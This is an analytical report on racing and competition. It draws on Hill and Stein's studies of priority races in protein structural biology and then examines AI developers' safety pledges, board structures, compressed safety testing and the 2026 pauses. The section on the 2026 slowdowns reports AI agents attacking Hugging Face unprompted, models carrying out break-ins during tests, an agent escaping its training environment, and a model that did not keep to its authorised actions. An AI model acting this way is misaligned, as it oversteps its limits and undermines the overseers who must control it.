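Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second. Careers are at stake in this race, and outsiders can measure both its speed and the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Hill and Stein tested whether competition for credit makes scientists hurry and do worse work. Their companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), measured what the second team loses.

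### What the Protein Data Bank records

The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, opened with seven structures in 1971 and now holds more than 150,000. Most come from X-ray crystallography. Scientists grow a protein into crystals, scatter X-rays off them, and build a model of the protein that fits the resulting pattern. They keep adjusting the model until they judge the fit good enough, so a team in a hurry can stop early.

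The archive records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it uploaded its finished structure, usually around the time it submitted a paper. The time between these dates is only a partial measure of how long a project took, because it covers the modelling and writing but not growing the crystals, which can be the slowest step.

Quality is easier to measure. Hill and Stein combine three scores: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model fits data that the team set aside for checking, and how much of the protein's backbone bends at unlikely angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so teams can't exaggerate them. The scores measure how well a team did its work, regardless of how much anyone cares about the protein.

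### Important proteins and hasty work

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses how long to work on a project, m, to maximise

exp(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πF + (1 − π)S].

Here r is the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards, P is the project's importance, and Q(m) is its quality after the scientist works for time m. The chance of finishing first is π, and F and S are the shares of credit for finishing first and second. Working longer raises Q(m) but lowers π.

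P multiplies everything else, so it doesn't affect the best choice of m if the threat from rivals stays the same. Important projects get less time only because they attract more rivals. This counts as racing, because if both teams had to work for the same length of time, neither could win by hurrying and both would prefer to take longer.

To test the model, they estimated how important each protein looked before anyone solved its structure. They did this by predicting how its paper would rank in citations over three years, using facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in actual rank, but scientists choosing a project would have had much the same information.

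They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The main results cover 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, each the first of its kind in the archive. About 6% of the less important proteins were in a close race, in which a second team had uploaded its own version before the first team's became public. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the important proteins. Teams finished the structures of important proteins about two and a half months sooner than the others, which typically took 1.8 years. These structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to the top of its bottom quarter.

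Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the quality gap between structures of important proteins and others. Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty well, reduced the gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared structures solved under the same lead scientist, in case careless scientists prefer important proteins. The quality gap shrank by about a quarter but remained clear, while the difference in time was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that competition lowers quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shortens this part of the work.

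### Consortia with less to gain from being first

About a fifth of the structures in the full sample came from structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups that try to solve a wide variety of proteins and so make later structures easier to find. No authority limits how fast consortia or other laboratories work, but consortia have less to gain from being first because they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

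The consortia are faster overall, partly because they often don't write a paper. The table therefore uses the study's estimates to compare each group's work on important proteins with its own work on unimportant ones.

| Change for important proteins | University and company laboratories | Consortia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to upload | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
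| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

For unimportant proteins, the two groups' quality is about the same. The gap opens as the proteins become more important and the competition increases.

The quality of the consortia's structures also falls somewhat for important proteins, perhaps because these proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture. In that case, competition explains only the difference of 0.39. Alternatively, the consortia may still care a little about being first, in which case competition explains more. Hill and Stein prefer the smaller figure, which they consider conservative. But the consortia also credit an average of eight people on each structure, compared with fewer than five for other teams. If larger teams help most with important proteins, even the smaller figure could be too high.

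Hill and Stein avoided this problem with a survey experiment. They gave scientists in several fields hypothetical projects and randomly varied how important or competitive each one seemed. The scientists expected more competition for important projects. When they believed competition was intense, they chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers are only about imagined projects, but they are consistent with the data from the archive.

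These findings are good evidence against the strong version of the missing-authority explanation, which predicts that a smaller prize won't reduce racing as long as nobody can enforce a limit. The consortia are also an example of institutional design, since their funders created them to cover many proteins rather than to win races. But the design seems to have worked by changing what scientists gain from being first, which supports sceptics who doubt that design is a separate cause.

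### The measured cost of coming second

Gan had to assume the size of the prize for AI labs, but researchers can use the archive to measure the prize for scientists. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had uploaded its structure before the winner's became public. The archive hides new structures until publication, so the losers had normally finished before they could see the winning result.

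In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before Leiden did, and it became public two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

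On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, or about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. They were also about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the citation gap seems to come from where the papers were published. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the gap was 16%, and it fell to 4% after adjusting for the journal.

Losing also affects careers. In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations for their later work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. The races weren't randomised, and winners were slightly more likely to come from highly ranked universities, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results for the papers.

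So the prize is real, but science is far from the winner-take-all contest that many economic models assume.

### Scientists' exaggerated fears

In 2019, Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The 822 who responded greatly overestimated both the chance of losing the race to publish and how much losing would hurt them. The last column of the table covers races in which the loser was beaten soon after uploading and one of the papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, which makes them more like the imagined case.

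| | Scientists' average estimate | All projects | More comparable projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after submission | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

An example with invented numbers shows how such a mistake could cause haste. A team can submit its paper now, with a 60% chance of being first, or spend three more months on it. The extra work would lower that chance to 45% but earn the paper 10% more citations, whether or not it is first. If the team submits now and is first, the paper will get 100 citations.

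| Citations lost by coming second | Expected citations if it submits now | Expected citations if it works longer |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, as measured | 92 | 97 |
| 59%, as scientists believe | 76 | 74 |

The team should keep working if it knows how much losing the race would actually hurt it, but it will submit now if it shares the average scientist's belief about that harm. Its rivals and its chance of winning are the same in both cases.

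Some of the haste in structural biology may therefore come from scientists overestimating how likely they are to lose the race or how much losing would hurt them. Correcting either mistake could slow the race without an authority or any change in the prize. Hill and Stein suggest that better information might ease scientists' fears, but they didn't test this.

The size of the mistake is uncertain. Only 9% of the scientists contacted responded, and the most worried may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlapped with theirs in ways the archive doesn't record. Even if the average risk of losing is 3%, another few months of work could raise it a lot. These figures don't measure that added risk, which is what matters to a team deciding whether to wait.

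### Changing the prize without an authority

Science also has "no central arbiter" that gives the first team legally binding credit, as Hill and Stein put it. Editors and readers decide who gets credit, and they favour well-known laboratories. A well-known laboratory gets 65% of the pair's citations when it beats a little-known one, but a little-known laboratory gets only 46% when it wins.

Journals have no power over how fast laboratories work, but they can change the rewards for publishing. *PLoS Biology* now considers papers that confirm or extend a recently published result, so scientists lose less by coming second. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* describes a simulation of competing scientists in which rewarding the first discovery led them to use smaller samples, making their research less reliable. Better rewards for second results weakened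 this effect, which suggests that this kind of reform could work. The simulation also implies that journals could lower quality by speeding up their decisions.

Even without such reforms, an honour system discouraged crystallographers from taking on projects that others had already started when the field was small, but it broke down as the field became larger and more competitive. This history, which Hill and Stein mention only briefly, suggests that crystallographers could restrain themselves without an authority, but not once the field had grown.

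Neither study shows what an authority would have done, because neither compares scientists under an enforced speed limit with scientists who had none. A regulator might have slowed the race much more than a smaller prize did, or it might have delayed useful discoveries. Competition also has benefits. Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* that it "can encourage effort and timely disclosure of discoveries."

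The studies also provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. Poor structures harm other people, because later teams have to repeat the work and drug designers need accurate models. About 35% of the structures from university and company laboratories fall short of a suggested standard of detail for drug design. But later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Nobody could repair a catastrophe this way. That might lead AI developers to take more care, but it might not if most of the harm would fall on others.

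### Records that would allow a similar test for AI

A similar study of AI would need records of how long and how well companies tested each model. Release dates alone aren't enough, because a company might release a model early after thorough testing or late after very little.

| Protein record | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Date of X-ray data collection | Date when the final version of the model was ready for safety testing |
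| Date of upload | Dates when testing ended and the model was released |
| Quality scores | Results of the same outside tests on every model, and serious faults found after release |
| Predicted importance | Forecasts of the model's use or revenue, made before testing began |
| Rival teams' dates | Rivals' planned release dates, and what the company believed about them at the time |
| Consortia | Developers that gain little from being first, such as public research institutes |

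If companies were racing for the prize, they would test their most valuable models for less time and miss more faults in them. This pattern would be weaker among developers with less to gain. Researchers would also need to know how many people and how much computing power each company used for testing, since better tools can shorten testing without making it less careful. An outside body would have to check the dates and faults, as the archive checks its quality scores.

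The records of what companies believed about their rivals would be especially useful, because comparing them with the rivals' actual plans might show whether companies had hurried to beat a release that was never close. But even with complete records, researchers would have far fewer AI models to study than protein structures, so they might detect only large effects.

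## Safety pledges and company structures under competition

AI developers have tried remedies similar to the honour system and the consortia in structural biology. OpenAI and Anthropic each promised in writing to stop under certain conditions, and each set up a board meant to put the company's mission ahead of its investors. Both had dropped those promises by the spring of 2026. The boards remain, but OpenAI's directors lost the only open fight either board has had with its chief executive.

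### Promises to stop

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory without a commercial product. In the charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

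A promise like this could matter a good deal if a company kept it, because in Gan's model a race between two labs is less dangerous than one among three. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, how close the rival was and what assistance meant, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". With terms this loose, outsiders would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, which gave it a reason to keep up with every rival until it had to help one.

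OpenAI's new statement of principles, published in April 2026, left out the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that drives people to do crazy things, and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. His reasoning gives one argument against helping a single leader to win. A company with many billions of dollars in outside funding could also hardly offer to hand its work to a competitor.

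Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was more precise. It set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels used in biology laboratories, and required Anthropic to have safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't meet this requirement. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The pause depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

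Anthropic's policy did affect at least one release. In May 2025 the company applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make weapons. Eight days earlier, it had revised the policy to narrow the insider threats that security at that level had to withstand. Anthropic had written the rules and ran most of the tests itself, and it could change both.

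### Clauses that depend on rivals

Even in the 2023 policy, Anthropic said that it might loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version went further. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the total risk publicly and press the US government to act.

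Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, since one company's precautions benefit society much less if other developers don't take them too.

OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for testing and releasing dangerous models. Under the framework, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, summarizes this as a rule that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well.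 That summary omits the conditions, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

The argument that a second careless company adds little risk is sound for some dangers. If one public system will already explain how to make a poison, a second one that does so adds less risk. The argument is much weaker for accidents that each system could cause by itself. If two systems each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the second raises the chance of at least one disaster from 10% to 19%.

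The three clauses are also one-sided, because each let a company relax its standards if a rival was careless but did not commit it to do more if a rival was careful. A careless release by one of the three companies could therefore lower standards at the other two, and nothing comparable would raise them again.

### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, effective 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases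 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

Under its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In exchange, the policy provides for more disclosure through a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with rules for external review. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

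The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning, because a firm that slows down alone while level with its rival loses profit without removing any risk. But this was just as true in September 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says what changed was its hope that others would follow. It also had far more to lose in 2026 by pausing and falling behind for a few months, because its revenue had grown 12-fold in 2025, to about $4.6 billion, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

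| Document | Condition | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Stop competing and help the rival |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its own models outgrow its safeguards | Pause |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | Perhaps lower its own, and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Perhaps not adopt all of its own |
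| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Perhaps adjust its own, after saying so |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no significant lead | Not pause |

### OpenAI's board against its staff

A promise is easier to keep if the people who run a company gain less by breaking it. In 2019 OpenAI set up a business under its non-profit and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was meant to keep it from trying to "capture value without bound" and releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

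The cap on investors' profits was a weak restraint because an investor who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion. Below that limit, each dollar of profit was worth as much to the investor as it would have been without a cap. The non-profit's board was a stronger safeguard on paper, because it controlled the business and answered to no shareholders. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

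On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and no vote. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

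The employees had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But loyalty to Altman and anger at directors who wouldn't explain themselves would have led many to sign the letter anyway. The letter complained that the directors had told managers the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The directors had a point, given the charter, but they could not carry out the mission without the people who were threatening to leave.

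During the crisis, the directors also approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and leading the combined company, Reuters reported at the time. He declined. This is perhaps the closest OpenAI has come to joining forces with a safety-conscious rival, though there is no sign that the directors were acting on that clause of the charter.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded, according to OpenAI's summary, that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost her seat, has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Even by her account, the directors weren't trying to enforce a slower schedule, so the episode is not a simple case of money stopping a board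 from slowing the race.

The OpenAI crisis shows how little a board controls when its staff can leave together. The directors had legal power over OpenAI, but Microsoft could offer the company's employees salaries and computing power elsewhere. If the directors had been trying to slow development, their decision would have applied only within OpenAI. Employees who left for Microsoft would have stayed under the same limits only if a rule had bound both companies.

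### The end of the profit cap

Investors who could not vote to change OpenAI's structure later used contracts to press for changes. Those who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. OpenAI at first planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Altman told staff that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it seemed there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

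In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the directors, and Microsoft held about 27%. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns, but the attorneys general won a condition that the directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security.

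The attorneys general used their public authority over a leading developer, but the agreement bound only OpenAI. Its terms may not last. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

Critics also pointed to the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal with the restructuring, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates it to the 2024 version. The removal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new sentence, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 charter, which dealt with safety in separate clauses. The profit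 cap and the promise to assist a rival were more substantial losses.

### Anthropic's Trust and its stock listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted it would develop AI safely. They made their own company a public benefit corporation, a structure OpenAI's business adopted later. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how such a company balances profit against its public purpose, so people harmed by a model could not use that law against Anthropic.

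The more unusual part of Anthropic's structure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public filing for its stock listing. Their appointees became a majority in April 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes.

Others have kept ways to bypass the trustees. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors had a power over the Trust that Fortune described as a kill switch. Since the listing, one share held by the founders' company has carried 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the Trust's own directors. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, that share lapses only after a long transition that begins when fewer than three founders remain.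 In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, Anthropic's share classes formally grant the power that OpenAI's staff discovered they had in November 2023.

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they can't order Anthropic to go faster, but the founders are shareholders too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders still held about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion, and the listing was expected to make thousands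 of current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. The shares rose 17% on the first day, which added about $25 billion to the founders' stake.

In a draft prospectus reviewed by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. The company described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." Two customers provided almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers could leave easily because they had no long contracts, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report on the same draft.

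Anthropic has also agreed to buy around $450 billion of cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. It can meet these bills only if it keeps growing or raising money. But it had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so a pause of some months would not have bankrupted it.

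According to thezvi's summary of the filing, Anthropic does not intend to slow down by itself and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. But eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that the company was postponing training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He also argued that voluntary measures were not enough and that only a law could make every company comply.

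### Less time for safety tests

A company that promises to test its models, but not for how long, can keep its written promises and still become less careful. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported complaints from OpenAI employees that the company had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o, a model released that May, into one week. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe to release. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to show the model before Google's developer conference, which opened the day after the launch.

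The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas some testers had been given six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

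That answer could be true, since shorter tests are not always worse. The reports rely heavily on people who thought the tests inadequate, and nobody has published a record that would settle the matter. The launch date of GPT-4o is stronger evidence of competitive pressure, because a rival's conference gives a company a reason to finish by a certain day regardless of how long the tests need.

Google faced a related complaint in 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a safety report. The company said the early version was experimental and that it had already tested the model. The delay left outsiders unable to check those tests, but it doesn't show that Google shortened them.

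### Why the promises gave way

The companies mostly blame the lack of an authority over their rivals. This fits every clause that depends on a rival's conduct, as well as the ease with which OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft. But no such authority existed in 2023 either, when Anthropic promised to pause, so its absence can explain why the promise was hard to keep but not why Anthropic gave it up in 2026. Anthropic's disappointment that others did not follow could explain the timing, although a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons would probably give the same explanation.

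Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of the year, based on the $16.3 billion total reported by WGCU. Developers may also rewrite their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification. Because the law can punish a company for breaking its promises, it gives the company a reason to promise less. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed its policy for this reason.

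The gains to investors and staff explain the timing better. Anthropic made its promise to pause while its revenue was small and withdrew it while revenue was growing very fast. OpenAI removed its profit cap after investors made their money conditional on a new structure. But money doesn't explain everything. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman for reasons other than the pace of development, and Anthropic delayed its next model when its founders had more wealth at stake than ever.

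The promises were also badly designed. Nobody outside the companies could rule that one had been broken, and breaking one carried no penalty. Anthropic's suppliers of computing power can sue it for breaking their contracts, but nobody could sue it for failing to pause, even though the same company made both commitments under the same government. Neither OpenAI's vague promise nor Anthropic's much clearer one held, which suggests that clear wording alone isn't enough. Neither company tried a promise with a penalty, so we can't tell from these cases whether one would have held.

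The first table in this report, where the shared cost of racing is 1, shows why a company might refuse such a penalty. Suppose a developer deposits money that it forfeits if it races. A deposit of more than 2 would make it pace whatever its rival did. But a rival that had made no deposit would still race, so the developer would get 3 instead of the 5 it could have got by making no deposit and racing too. If both made the deposit, both would pace and get 6 each.

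The developer could protect itself with a deposit that it forfeits only if it races while its rival paces. If it made that promise alone, its rival would still race, so it would never forfeit the deposit and the outcome would not change. If both made the promise, with deposits of more than 1, the game would become a stag hunt, and each would have good reason to pace as long as it expected the other to. Two American companies could in principle write this into a contract and have the courts enforce it, if competition law allowed. They would also need someone they both trusted to decide who had raced first. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each wrote clauses that leave that decision to the company itself.

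## The slowdowns of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced several pauses between August and November 2026, the last of which was Anthropic's delay of its next flagship model. No federal law limited the pace of AI development in those months, yet both companies slowed down. This suggests that the lack of a common limit is not enough by itself to keep developers racing. But both companies also used the occasion to ask for a common limit.

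### From the Hugging Face attack to a call for pacing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models during safety tests. Also in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) counts the letter among the forerunners of the limits that OpenAI proposed in November.

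OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on its newest models meant for release. It cited the July attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

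By 11 September he was considering a less unilateral approach, telling staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The next day, Amodei published an essay that made the case in public.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The Hugging Face attack had also persuaded Amodei that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

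He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He believed the current models were worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Gan's model, he was claiming that a month of delay now increased safety more than it used to.

He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis endorsed variations on the plan within hours.

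Musk's version was much weaker. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities could make restraint harder to sustain, because it would lengthen the lag before deployment, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms are tempted to cheat during that lag.

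### What stopped and what carried on

OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment and reached a public chatbot. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

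On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
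|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests; the release of Astra, which began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | As above |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Hacking tests by outside groups; riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
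| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | No end date; until it was confident in new safeguards | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Sale of models already released |

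OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* gives the end date of the company's largest run, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives the terms of Anthropic's August pause.

The pauses changed work inside the companies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. In mid-August, a significant number of projects were still waiting for OpenAI to upgrade their environments. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees.

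Other developers kept releasing models. In August alone, Meta released Muse Glimmer, xAI released Grok 4.6 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash, as Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac and Bloomberg reported. PYMNTS contrasted Meta with OpenAI in an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay. Anthropic itself released two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

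These releases show that the slowdown didn't spread across the industry. Developers must have begun work on most of these models before the pauses, so the releases aren't evidence that anyone sped up to exploit the slowdown.

### What the pauses cost

In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figures. If they are right, OpenAI gave up something valuable though no law required it to. If the pause did little to weaken its position, it is weaker evidence of how far a developer can slow down while competing with others.

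OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had brought significant expense and delays to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the reports are correct, the company also missed its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

But the August pause didn't prevent the release of Astra two weeks later. Altman had said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. By 11 September, Astra's popularity had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing some training, since it could use the freed computers to serve customers. It isn't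 clear how far OpenAI did so.

Amodei made a similar claim about an earlier delay, writing in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from Tech Trenches, quotes this and points out that the four-month delay received far less publicity than the six-week one.

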